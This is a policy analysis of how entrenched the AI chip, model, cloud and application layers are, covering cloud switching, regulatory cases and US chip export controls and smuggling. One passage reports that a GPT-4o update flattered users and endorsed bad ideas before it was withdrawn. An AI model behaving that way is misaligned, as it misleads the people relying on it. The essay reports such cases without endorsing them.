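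Some companies matter because they connect groups that otherwise have few ties. Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort organisations into closely linked communities, then counted each organisation's links outside its own community. In computing hardware, Nvidia has 165 such links and AMD, the next highest, has 48. Among model developers, OpenAI has 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. Because Nvidia's lead over its nearest rival is so much larger, a failure there would be harder to work around than a failure at any one developer, which fits the chip layer's high scores.

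Cen and colleagues also calculate HHIs, but use each organisation's share of ties instead of its share of sales. Hardware is again more concentrated than models, scoring 540 against 360 on the usual scale. Both scores are far below Akimitsu's because a $250 billion purchase commitment counts no more than a small trial. They report that concentration is rising. The share of ties held by the top tenth of organisations did rise, but so did the number of equal-sized organisations that would give the same level of concentration, which suggests that concentration fell. With thousands of new companies entering the data, the trend is unclear.

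The length of a relationship is another possible sign of entrenchment. Among the pairs Cen and colleagues list, Microsoft and OpenAI appear together most often, in all 48 months, while Anthropic and Google appear together in 44. But a long relationship can change a great deal in ways that counting months doesn't capture. By April 2026, one document in the collection described the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as "transactional, not exclusive", and OpenAI had become freer to use other suppliers.

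Investment also links layers that look separate. In 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral for about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategy advisory committee. A rule on frontier training would thus affect even a company as specialised and far upstream as ASML, although Mistral is a small part of its business.

Cen and colleagues rank suppliers and buyers, placing TSMC furthest upstream and the American armed forces and federal agencies among the furthest downstream. A government that wants to steer AI is often also a customer and may be reluctant to disrupt its own supply.

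The map is least complete where it matters most to the argument about layers. It relies on English-language public documents and on searches that begin with model developers, so it probably misses many chip suppliers' private contracts and most of the businesses that use AI applications. Cen and colleagues expect to widen the search.

### How the ranking changes with the indicator

The table below collects the available figures. "Measured" means someone counted or tested the thing directly, and "estimate" covers surveys, market research, accounting assumptions and calculations from incomplete data. The second column combines frontier training with the sale of the resulting models, because most of the data are about sales.

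| Indicator | Chips | Frontier training and models | Cloud | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (HHI) | 4,174 for memory to 10,000 for lithography (estimates) | 490 by developer; 1,150 to 2,770 by use or spending (estimates) | 1,410 (estimate) | Gap |
| Switching cost | Gap | 26 times the price with a stored copy, or 44% less without one (measured for one pair of models) | Gap | Gap; 82% of surveyed users have two or more assistants |
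| Depth of dependence | 1,017 organisations within two steps of Nvidia (estimate) | 852 within two steps of OpenAI (estimate) | 1,018 within two steps of Amazon (estimate) | 0.5% to 3.5% of American working hours in 2024 (estimate) |
| Asset lifetime | About 6 years for servers (estimate) | Gap | 7 to 40 years for data centres (estimate) | Gap |
| Time to build a substitute | About 4.5 years for a TSMC factory (measured) | A few months for public models to catch up (estimate) | Gap | Gap |
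| Persistence of market shares | Gap | 42 points changed hands in two years (estimate) | Gap | Gap |
| Reversal cost | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Actors a rule must bind | 1 for lithography, 3 for memory (measured) | 5 to 10 in the United States (estimate) | 3 for 63% of the market (estimate) | Gap |

Chips look easiest to steer if we count the companies a rule must bind, but hardest if we measure the time needed to build a substitute. Models look unusually fluid judging by market share, but less so given how rarely companies' teams change supplier. Cloud is more concentrated than models by Akimitsu's measure of use, but much less concentrated by companies' spending.

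The evidence has the most gaps for applications, which is a problem for an argument that starts by calling them entrenched. The figure for working hours measures how much people used AI, not how much work would stop without it. Evidence from individual industries and on what happens when cloud customers try to leave can fill some of these gaps, but neither gives a single number for the whole layer.

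Several indicators also measure features that can either hinder or help a regulator, because whatever makes a layer hard to replace can make a rule on it hard to evade. Edianto and colleagues could combine their indicators because they all related to how hard it would be to close coal plants early. A single entrenchment score for AI would combine obstacles to some policies with advantages for others.

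A government has to decide what it wants to change before it chooses an indicator. To restrict who can buy advanced chips, it needs to know how many sellers there are and how soon others could replace them. To make hospitals stop using a particular AI product, it needs to know how much of their work depends on the product and what they would use instead.

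## How hard applications and cloud platforms are to change

The case for acting on chips and training runs assumes that governments have largely lost control of the layers people use. If they haven't, such action is less urgent, because officials could correct many of AI's harms where they appear. AI applications have many users, but that doesn't necessarily make them hard to change.

### How many people use AI, and what would stop without it

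The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that only 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Larger firms use it more. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, the 18% of firms that used AI around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers. At least half of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it.

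Individuals are more likely than firms to use AI. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports a quarterly survey of adults. Between August 2024 and November 2025, the share using generative AI for work rose from 33% to 41%, and the share using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%. Some of the gap between firms and workers arises because the 18% figure for firms counts a corner shop and a bank equally. Weighting by employment narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The rest may come from staff using chatbots that their employers haven't formally adopted, though the two surveys also ask different questions.

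Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that business adoption of AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. Growth is harder to judge across November 2025, when the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function, because figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

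OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users worldwide. The economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues studied the company's records up to mid-2025 and found that more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work.

All these figures measure how many people or firms use AI, not how much they depend on it. A firm that drafts sales emails with a chatbot could write them itself the next day if it lost access. A firm that has handed its customer service to AI agents and let its staff go would need longer to recover, yet adoption surveys count both firms equally. The best hint of dependence in the American data is that 57% of the firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often including sales. This suggests that most of them rely on it only lightly, although one function can be vital.

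Reliance on the cloud is better documented. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) surveyed 420 business users for *Data Act Cloud* (2026). Most described their cloud providers as important or crucial to running the business.

### Why customers rarely leave a cloud provider

The *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (July 2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reports that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. More customers use several providers at once, but even large customers usually spend most of their money with one.

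A retailer that moves its sales records and website from Amazon's cloud to Google's may have to pay an egress fee to take its data out. If its website relies on a database service that only Amazon offers, programmers must rewrite the code to work with Google's nearest equivalent. Its engineers have to learn Google's tools, and the retailer pays for both clouds during the move. If it has signed a committed-spending agreement, which gives a discount in return for a promise to spend a certain amount with Amazon, the move could leave it short of that amount.

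The CMA concluded that committed-spending discounts, in their present form, do not harm competition, because rival providers can make profitable counter-offers. It was more critical of Microsoft, which charges Amazon and Google more for some of its business software than it charges some customers of its own cloud. A company that has used Windows and Microsoft databases for twenty years therefore has a reason to choose Microsoft's cloud before it compares the providers on anything else.

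The CMA considers egress fees a key commercial barrier, especially for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Hogg and Bulla (2026) reply in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that small businesses could always move their data freely and that large ones negotiate. They cite a report for the European Commission that put one-off transfer costs below 1% of a customer's yearly cloud bill. That figure is good evidence that fees alone don't keep customers from leaving altogether, but weaker evidence about customers who use two clouds side by side, since they pay again whenever data moves between them.

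Low switching doesn't prove that customers feel trapped, either. In the ACM's survey, those who had stayed were mostly satisfied, and two thirds of them had never tried to leave. But 52 of the 172 respondents who tried to move failed. Among those who succeeded, about half said the move had slowed or disrupted their business and about 40% had to pay the old provider, though slightly more than half called the move fairly easy.

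Of the Dutch respondents, 28.6% had changed provider at some time, a share that would take more than 30 years to reach at the British rate of less than 1% a year. The type of customer probably explains much of the difference. Nearly half of the Dutch respondents worked at firms with fewer than ten employees, and 61% used Google, which has a small share of the cloud infrastructure market. Many may have been thinking of email and shared documents, which are much easier to move than a bank's payment system.

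Most of this lock-in concerns ordinary computing. The CMA found that a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented the specialised chips used for AI, and that AI had not yet materially changed competition between clouds. A rule aimed at those chips would affect different customers from those who find it hard to leave their cloud provider.

### What regulators have achieved so far

The CMA panel that ran the British inquiry recommended investigating whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, a status that would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board accepted voluntary commitments instead. Kirkwood (2026) reports that this decision started a debate about whether the regulator was doing enough.

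According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Microsoft and Amazon agreed to give British customers at least 180 days to take their data out free of charge, even if they are moving only one service. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and Amazon 90. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses in parallel, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA said it was not yet clear how much this would widen customers' choice, and it had found no material progress on Microsoft's software licences.

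*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the two companies had dropped their exit fees and begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds. Reaching this point took about fifteen months from the finding of harm, and dropping the fees was easier than the other changes.

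The European Union chose legislation. Its Data Act has applied since September 2025 and gives every cloud customer a right to leave, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a law firm's annotated text, sets out in detail:

- The customer gives notice, which the contract may not set at more than two months.
- The provider then has 30 days to help with the move while keeping the service running.
- If that is technically impossible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days, and may take up to seven months.
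- Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge only what the switch costs it. After that date it may charge nothing for the switch.

The ban on switching fees leaves other obstacles in place. Providers can still charge penalties for ending a contract early. They can also bill the actual cost of transfers between clouds that a customer runs in parallel (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). The old provider has to export the data in a machine-readable format, but the customer and the new provider have to load it, and the customer is responsible for rewriting its own software. If Hogg and Bulla are right about the size of the fees, the ban removes one of the smaller obstacles to switching.

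The Act has visibly affected prices. Techzine (2025) reported that large providers were already scrapping transfer fees when the Act began to apply. The Act's effect on switching is still unknown. The ACM interviewed the 420 users before the Act applied, so the results are a baseline. Of those users, 44% had never heard of the Act.

Moving a whole economy to new suppliers would cost far more than moving a single customer. The Commission has proposed rules to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign clouds. *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) presents an estimate that they would cost €115 billion, six times the Commission's own figure. Peters writes for a trade association of technology companies, which has an interest in a high estimate. But even the Commission's figure, which that ratio implies is roughly €19 billion, would make the change expensive.

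AI may make switching providers cheaper. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work at least to some degree, and rewriting software is one of the switching costs that regulators have found hardest to reduce.

### Changing the model inside a product

Customers change AI models more readily than they change cloud platforms. In the survey of companies cited earlier, 11% of teams had changed model provider within a year, against the CMA's figure of less than 1% for cloud. The two studies covered different customers, so the comparison is rough, but a gap would make sense because an application typically sends text to a model and receives text back, so a developer can connect it to a different model with fairly small code changes. Testing takes longer, because instructions that worked well with one model may work badly with another.

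OpenAI's looser partnership with Microsoft has also weakened the tie between models and clouds. By October 2026, according to Hogg and Bulla, Amazon's customers could buy OpenAI's models too, so a business could switch clouds and keep the same model. They warn that cloud companies could restore the tie through marketplace discounts or by giving their own customers earlier access to new models.

Applications may be harder to replace than the models inside them, particularly when they come with software that an office already uses. A company unhappy with Microsoft's Copilot might quickly find another assistant but still struggle to give it the same access to the company's documents, calendars and email. The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and wants to check whether customers can freely choose other AI tools. Microsoft says its products are open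 to competitors. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling.

### Products that changed after release

A regulator can make a supplier alter its application, so changing an application doesn't always require moving customers to a different supplier. Several companies have made such changes under pressure.

Italy provided the first prominent case. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Eleven days later, the Italian data protection authority announced an order to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak, the lack of an age check and the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, 39 days after the leak. By then it had added a fuller privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of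 their data in training, and a screen asking users to confirm their age, which a child could pass by lying. The underlying model stayed in service with whatever it had learned from Italians' data. OpenAI said it was technically unable to correct false statements about a person, and offered deletion instead.

The block also let the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky study what happens when an AI product suddenly disappears. They first compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time. In their later study of over 36,000 programmers, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. In early 2023, even a group of heavy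 users either coped without the product or found a way back to it. Programmers have handed much more of their work to AI since, so another block might disrupt their work more.

The second case concerns Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the tool to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, about three weeks after the surge began, X said it would stop Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people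 into revealing clothes. Journalists soon found that the separate Grok app still made such edits. The change also could not remove copies that people had already saved and shared.

Protection for children who talk to companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, came much more slowly. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the service Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. A year later, California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users known to be minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It took effect in January 2026. Character.AI went further and stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, 21 months after the boy's death. Teenagers may get past the ban by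 lying about their age, and they can also turn to another service. A survey by the charity Common Sense Media in spring 2025 found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

A company can move faster when it agrees that something is wrong. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, users complained that it now flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Removing the model itself was harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested at losing a familiar companion that the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count about one user in a thousand still chose it each day.

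All of these cases ended in a change, so they can't show how often pressure fails. In these cases, once a company had decided to change a feature or a regulator had ordered it to, the change took about a month at most. OpenAI met Italy's demands in four weeks, and Character.AI completed its ban within a month of announcing it. The long delays came earlier, while parents, courts and legislators established that the product was causing harm and that the company was responsible. Italy acted quickly because its regulator could use an existing data protection law. A legislature that has to write a new law for each new harm will be slower, even if the company can easily change its software.

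### Replacing a supplier and giving up a practice

The claim that governments have lost control of applications is therefore true of only some applications. As long as a company runs a product on its own servers, an authority with power over the company can make it change the product for everyone at once. Regulators of cars or medicines rarely have this much control, since they must recall the goods one by one. Authorities lose this control when users run an open-weight model themselves.

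Control over whether AI is used at all is much weaker. Suppose a hospital replaces its typists with transcription software. If the software invents symptoms, the hospital can demand a correction or buy from a competitor, perhaps within months. Going back to typed notes would mean recruiting and training typists again, and every doctor would lose the time that the software had saved. Competition between suppliers makes the software easier to replace but may make it harder to give up, because cheap, interchangeable products encourage more hospitals to reorganise around them.

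Many of the harms discussed here came from a feature that a company could remove, such as an image editor or a chat mode open to children. Others would come from using AI for a task at all, whichever company supplied it. If pupils stop learning to write because chatbots do it for them, a better chatbot will not help, and banning one brand will lead them to switch to another.

The extent of that second kind of entrenchment is less certain than the number of users suggests. Most American businesses told the Census Bureau in 2026 that they did not use AI, and most of those that did used it in only a few functions. Many could still keep staff who know how to do the work without AI, the sort of flexibility Collingridge recommended. Large firms in finance, information and professional services are probably losing that option fastest, and their customers may depend on AI without having chosen to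 use it.

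## What controls on chips have achieved

Governments have made companies change AI products within weeks. It is harder to tell whether they can steer AI by controlling chips, because only the United States has tried on a large scale. Since October 2022, it has used export controls to decide which countries and companies may have advanced AI chips. Sellers need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, to send controlled goods to certain buyers.

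These controls test only part of the case for acting upstream. They show whether a government can find out where chips go, choose who gets them and enforce that choice, but they do not limit what American companies may train.

### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 US rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, anywhere in China. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists cutting off China's access to such chips as the first of the rule's aims. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts that the United States acted alone at first, then worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines.

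Nvidia soon had a chip that complied with the rule, the H800. It was a version of the H100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and the rule had used the speed of those exchanges to identify restricted chips. In October 2023, BIS dropped that test, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, which brought the H800 under the controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) notes that the update still required licences for the whole of China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. One expert commenting for CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, expected export controls to "remain a moving target".

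In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers, with different licensing terms for each, and controlled the weights of some AI models as well as chips. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

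Policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. The administration banned exports of the H20 in April and relented in July. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing a presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review.

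The January rule sets its ceiling in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has more memory but calculates no faster, so its TPP is the same, below the ceiling of 21,000.

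A seller must also limit its shipments of a given chip to China to half the number it ships to customers in the United States, and show that American orders will not suffer. An American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the seller has to name any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the government raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time. By contrast, CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes an older practice in which governments never used export controls to bargain.

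Even officials disagreed about what the rules meant. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that a gap in enforcement might have let such companies buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, while Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. The January rule lists foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies among the buyers that officials should presume to refuse, which supports the view that the licence requirement already existed. Even so, the requirement was not working well, because exporters could misread it for months.

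### Licences for rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to an opinion that BIS gave in 2009 and repeated in 2014. BIS said that a company that lets a foreigner use its computers over a network has not exported anything.

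The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The bill would give BIS clear authority over rented computing power. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the American policy institute IAPS, supports the bill but warns that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

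BIS did not wait for the Senate. Its interim final rule, a kind of regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it, came into force on 19 November. The rule avoids the old opinion by regulating the chips that go into a data centre instead of the rental itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) set out how it works:

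- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The data centre may be anywhere in the world.
- "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or at several that work together as one.
- If a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.
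- Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- The duty does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social network.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries under arms embargoes. China matters most among them because it has the companies with the money and skill to train leading models.

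The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or fewer of any newer and faster chip. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. They would need five months for a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule therefore stops a Chinese company without a licence from renting enough chips at one site to train a frontier model, but still lets it rent enough to train something like a leading model of early 2025. The company can also rent enough for ordinary use, since one copy of a model runs on a few dozen chips.

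The rule's second part now requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A third part makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad.

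Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. BIS never enforced that control, so the repeal changes little in practice, though it makes the export rules rely more on hardware controls. The American Action Forum notes that the government still restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

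Much about the rule may still change. BIS is taking comments until January, and Morrison Foerster thinks some of its statements about the legality of past rentals are open to challenge. The rule appeared in the week of a planned presidential visit to China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported.

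### How many restricted chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from several kinds of indirect evidence. They usually give their estimates in H100-equivalents, counting each chip as its peak speed divided by that of an H100. This lets them compare chips from different generations but ignores differences in memory and software.

CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Multiplying the listings by the stock sellers mentioned suggested a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers could easily exaggerate their stock.

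The most careful estimate of chip smuggling comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. Including undetected smuggling, Epoch AI is 90% confident that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

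Trade statistics are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is large, although two countries' records often differ for innocent reasons.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a more recent and higher figure of over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100s at the electricity use assumed earlier, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. The result falls within Epoch AI's range for 2025, though it covers nearly another year of smuggling.

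Enforcement has been slow even in the best-known case. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, has acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). American authorities suspect it of helping to move restricted chips to China, but investigators have not shown how many of its GPUs went there. If all of them did, and each counted as one H100, they would make up about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

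The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the official account of the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and federal agents inspected the company in person, after which the Department of Justice took over. Yet Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. As of 11 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began, EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported no charges against either company.

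The case became a public scandal that month, after reports of personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. It also divided the government, with the treasury secretary accusing Commerce of ignoring reports of smuggling. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Senator Tom Cotton had written to Commerce a year earlier, in October 2025, asking it to look into Megaspeed. Three days after the new rule became public, Yang (2026) reported a further leak of chips in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

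A chokepoint in manufacturing therefore doesn't guarantee control over where the chips go. After the first sale, a regulator has to track hundreds of thousands of small, valuable chips through many countries.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Smuggling weakened the controls, but they still had an effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises China's share to about 9%. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a larger Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. That would be 13% of the world total, which was above 15 million at the end of 2025 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*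 (2026).

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives higher figures. One of its writers added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another, who had not seen that result, estimated that China's AI services would need 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the second writer admits to much guesswork, and the first total includes rented chips that stay outside China.

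The fall in China's share is also weaker evidence than it looks, because American cloud companies have been buying chips at such an extraordinary rate that the share might have fallen even without US restrictions on sales. Prices are a better sign that Chinese buyers want chips they can't get. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Nvidia had just imposed a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners, which also made chips harder for Chinese customers to rent.

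Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to training it with less computing power. Companies have a motive to blame a shortage for their shortcomings, but DeepSeek made the second admission while promoting its own product.

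### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Huawei is the main Chinese substitute for Nvidia. Its main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs roughly 780 trillion operations a second, about four fifths as many as the H100, which Nvidia introduced three years earlier. Huawei has had more trouble with volume than with performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 of the earlier Ascend 910B in 2024. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally that year, most of them models Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export controls.

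The American think tank IFP (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could let up to a million chips into China, nearly all of them H200s. Those chips would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026, which implies domestic output of around 250,000 H100-equivalents. The American company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

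| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| China's own production in 2026 (implied by IFP's estimate) | about 250,000 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 |
| H200 sales that the January 2026 rule could allow (IFP) | up to 1 million |
| Google's TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI) | 2 million |
| World total at the start of 2026 (Epoch AI) | more than 15 million |

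If the estimates are right, one licensing decision could supply more chips to China than several years of smuggling. The rule's conditions may keep sales well below a million, because exporters can't ship to China if that would delay an American customer's order. Even so, how much computing power China gets depends at least as much on what Washington permits as on smuggling.

The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in chips. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that publicly available models, the best of which are Chinese, were at most a few months behind.

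China has about a tenth of the world's AI chips, yet its developers have stayed within months of the leaders. This may be partly because they could still buy weakened chips and rent good ones abroad. They can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. The lag doesn't show what they would have built with more chips. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Jack Clark of Anthropic said at a conference in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and lobbies for export controls, but his prediction is plausible.

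### Checking where a chip is

Officials could enforce the controls better if they knew where chips were after the sale. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 1,000 kilometres. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in the region, as long as the key stayed secret.

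Location verification is imprecise, but a regulator often needs to know only which country or region a chip is in. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location verification software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check does little about buyers who intend to break the rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would make location verification compulsory for advanced chips that leave the United States. Its supporters want it to apply first to new chips, which would soon make up most of the world's stock, though chips already in China would remain untracked.

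BIS also can't tell from a chip's location who is using it. A company in Shanghai can rent an H100 that has never left Malaysia, so BIS would still depend on data centres to check their customers. ChinaTalk argues that without information about who is using the chips, the American government can't tell how China uses its computing power. In early December, Nanos and colleagues expected Congress to take up the Remote Access Security Act again, along with the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment.

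### Did the controls slow China or help Huawei?

High black-market prices, the small output of Chinese chip factories, and developers' complaints make it likely that Chinese companies have had fewer and worse chips than they would have had in an open market. How far this has held back their models is much less certain, and the best-known Chinese successes don't settle the question. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s, which Nvidia was allowed to sell to China until October 2023, so R1 showed what a skilled team could do under a loose rule.

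Critics reply that the controls have directed money to a rival industry. A Chinese cloud company that can't count on Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei, even if Huawei's chips are worse. The company's purchases help finance better chips, and its programmers write code for Huawei's chips instead of for CUDA, Nvidia's software. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay makes this argument and puts the cost to chip companies worldwide at hundreds of billions of dollars. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which found that controls imposed significant costs on the American firms whose technology they were supposed to protect.

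The mechanism that critics describe is convincing, and Huawei had won 28% of the Chinese market by 2025. But China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so nobody knows how much of the growth the controls caused. The critics' case is also mainly a forecast about the 2030s, because the industry is still small. It makes 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, too few to replace the chips that China has lost access to, partly because Washington and its allies also restrict chipmaking machines.

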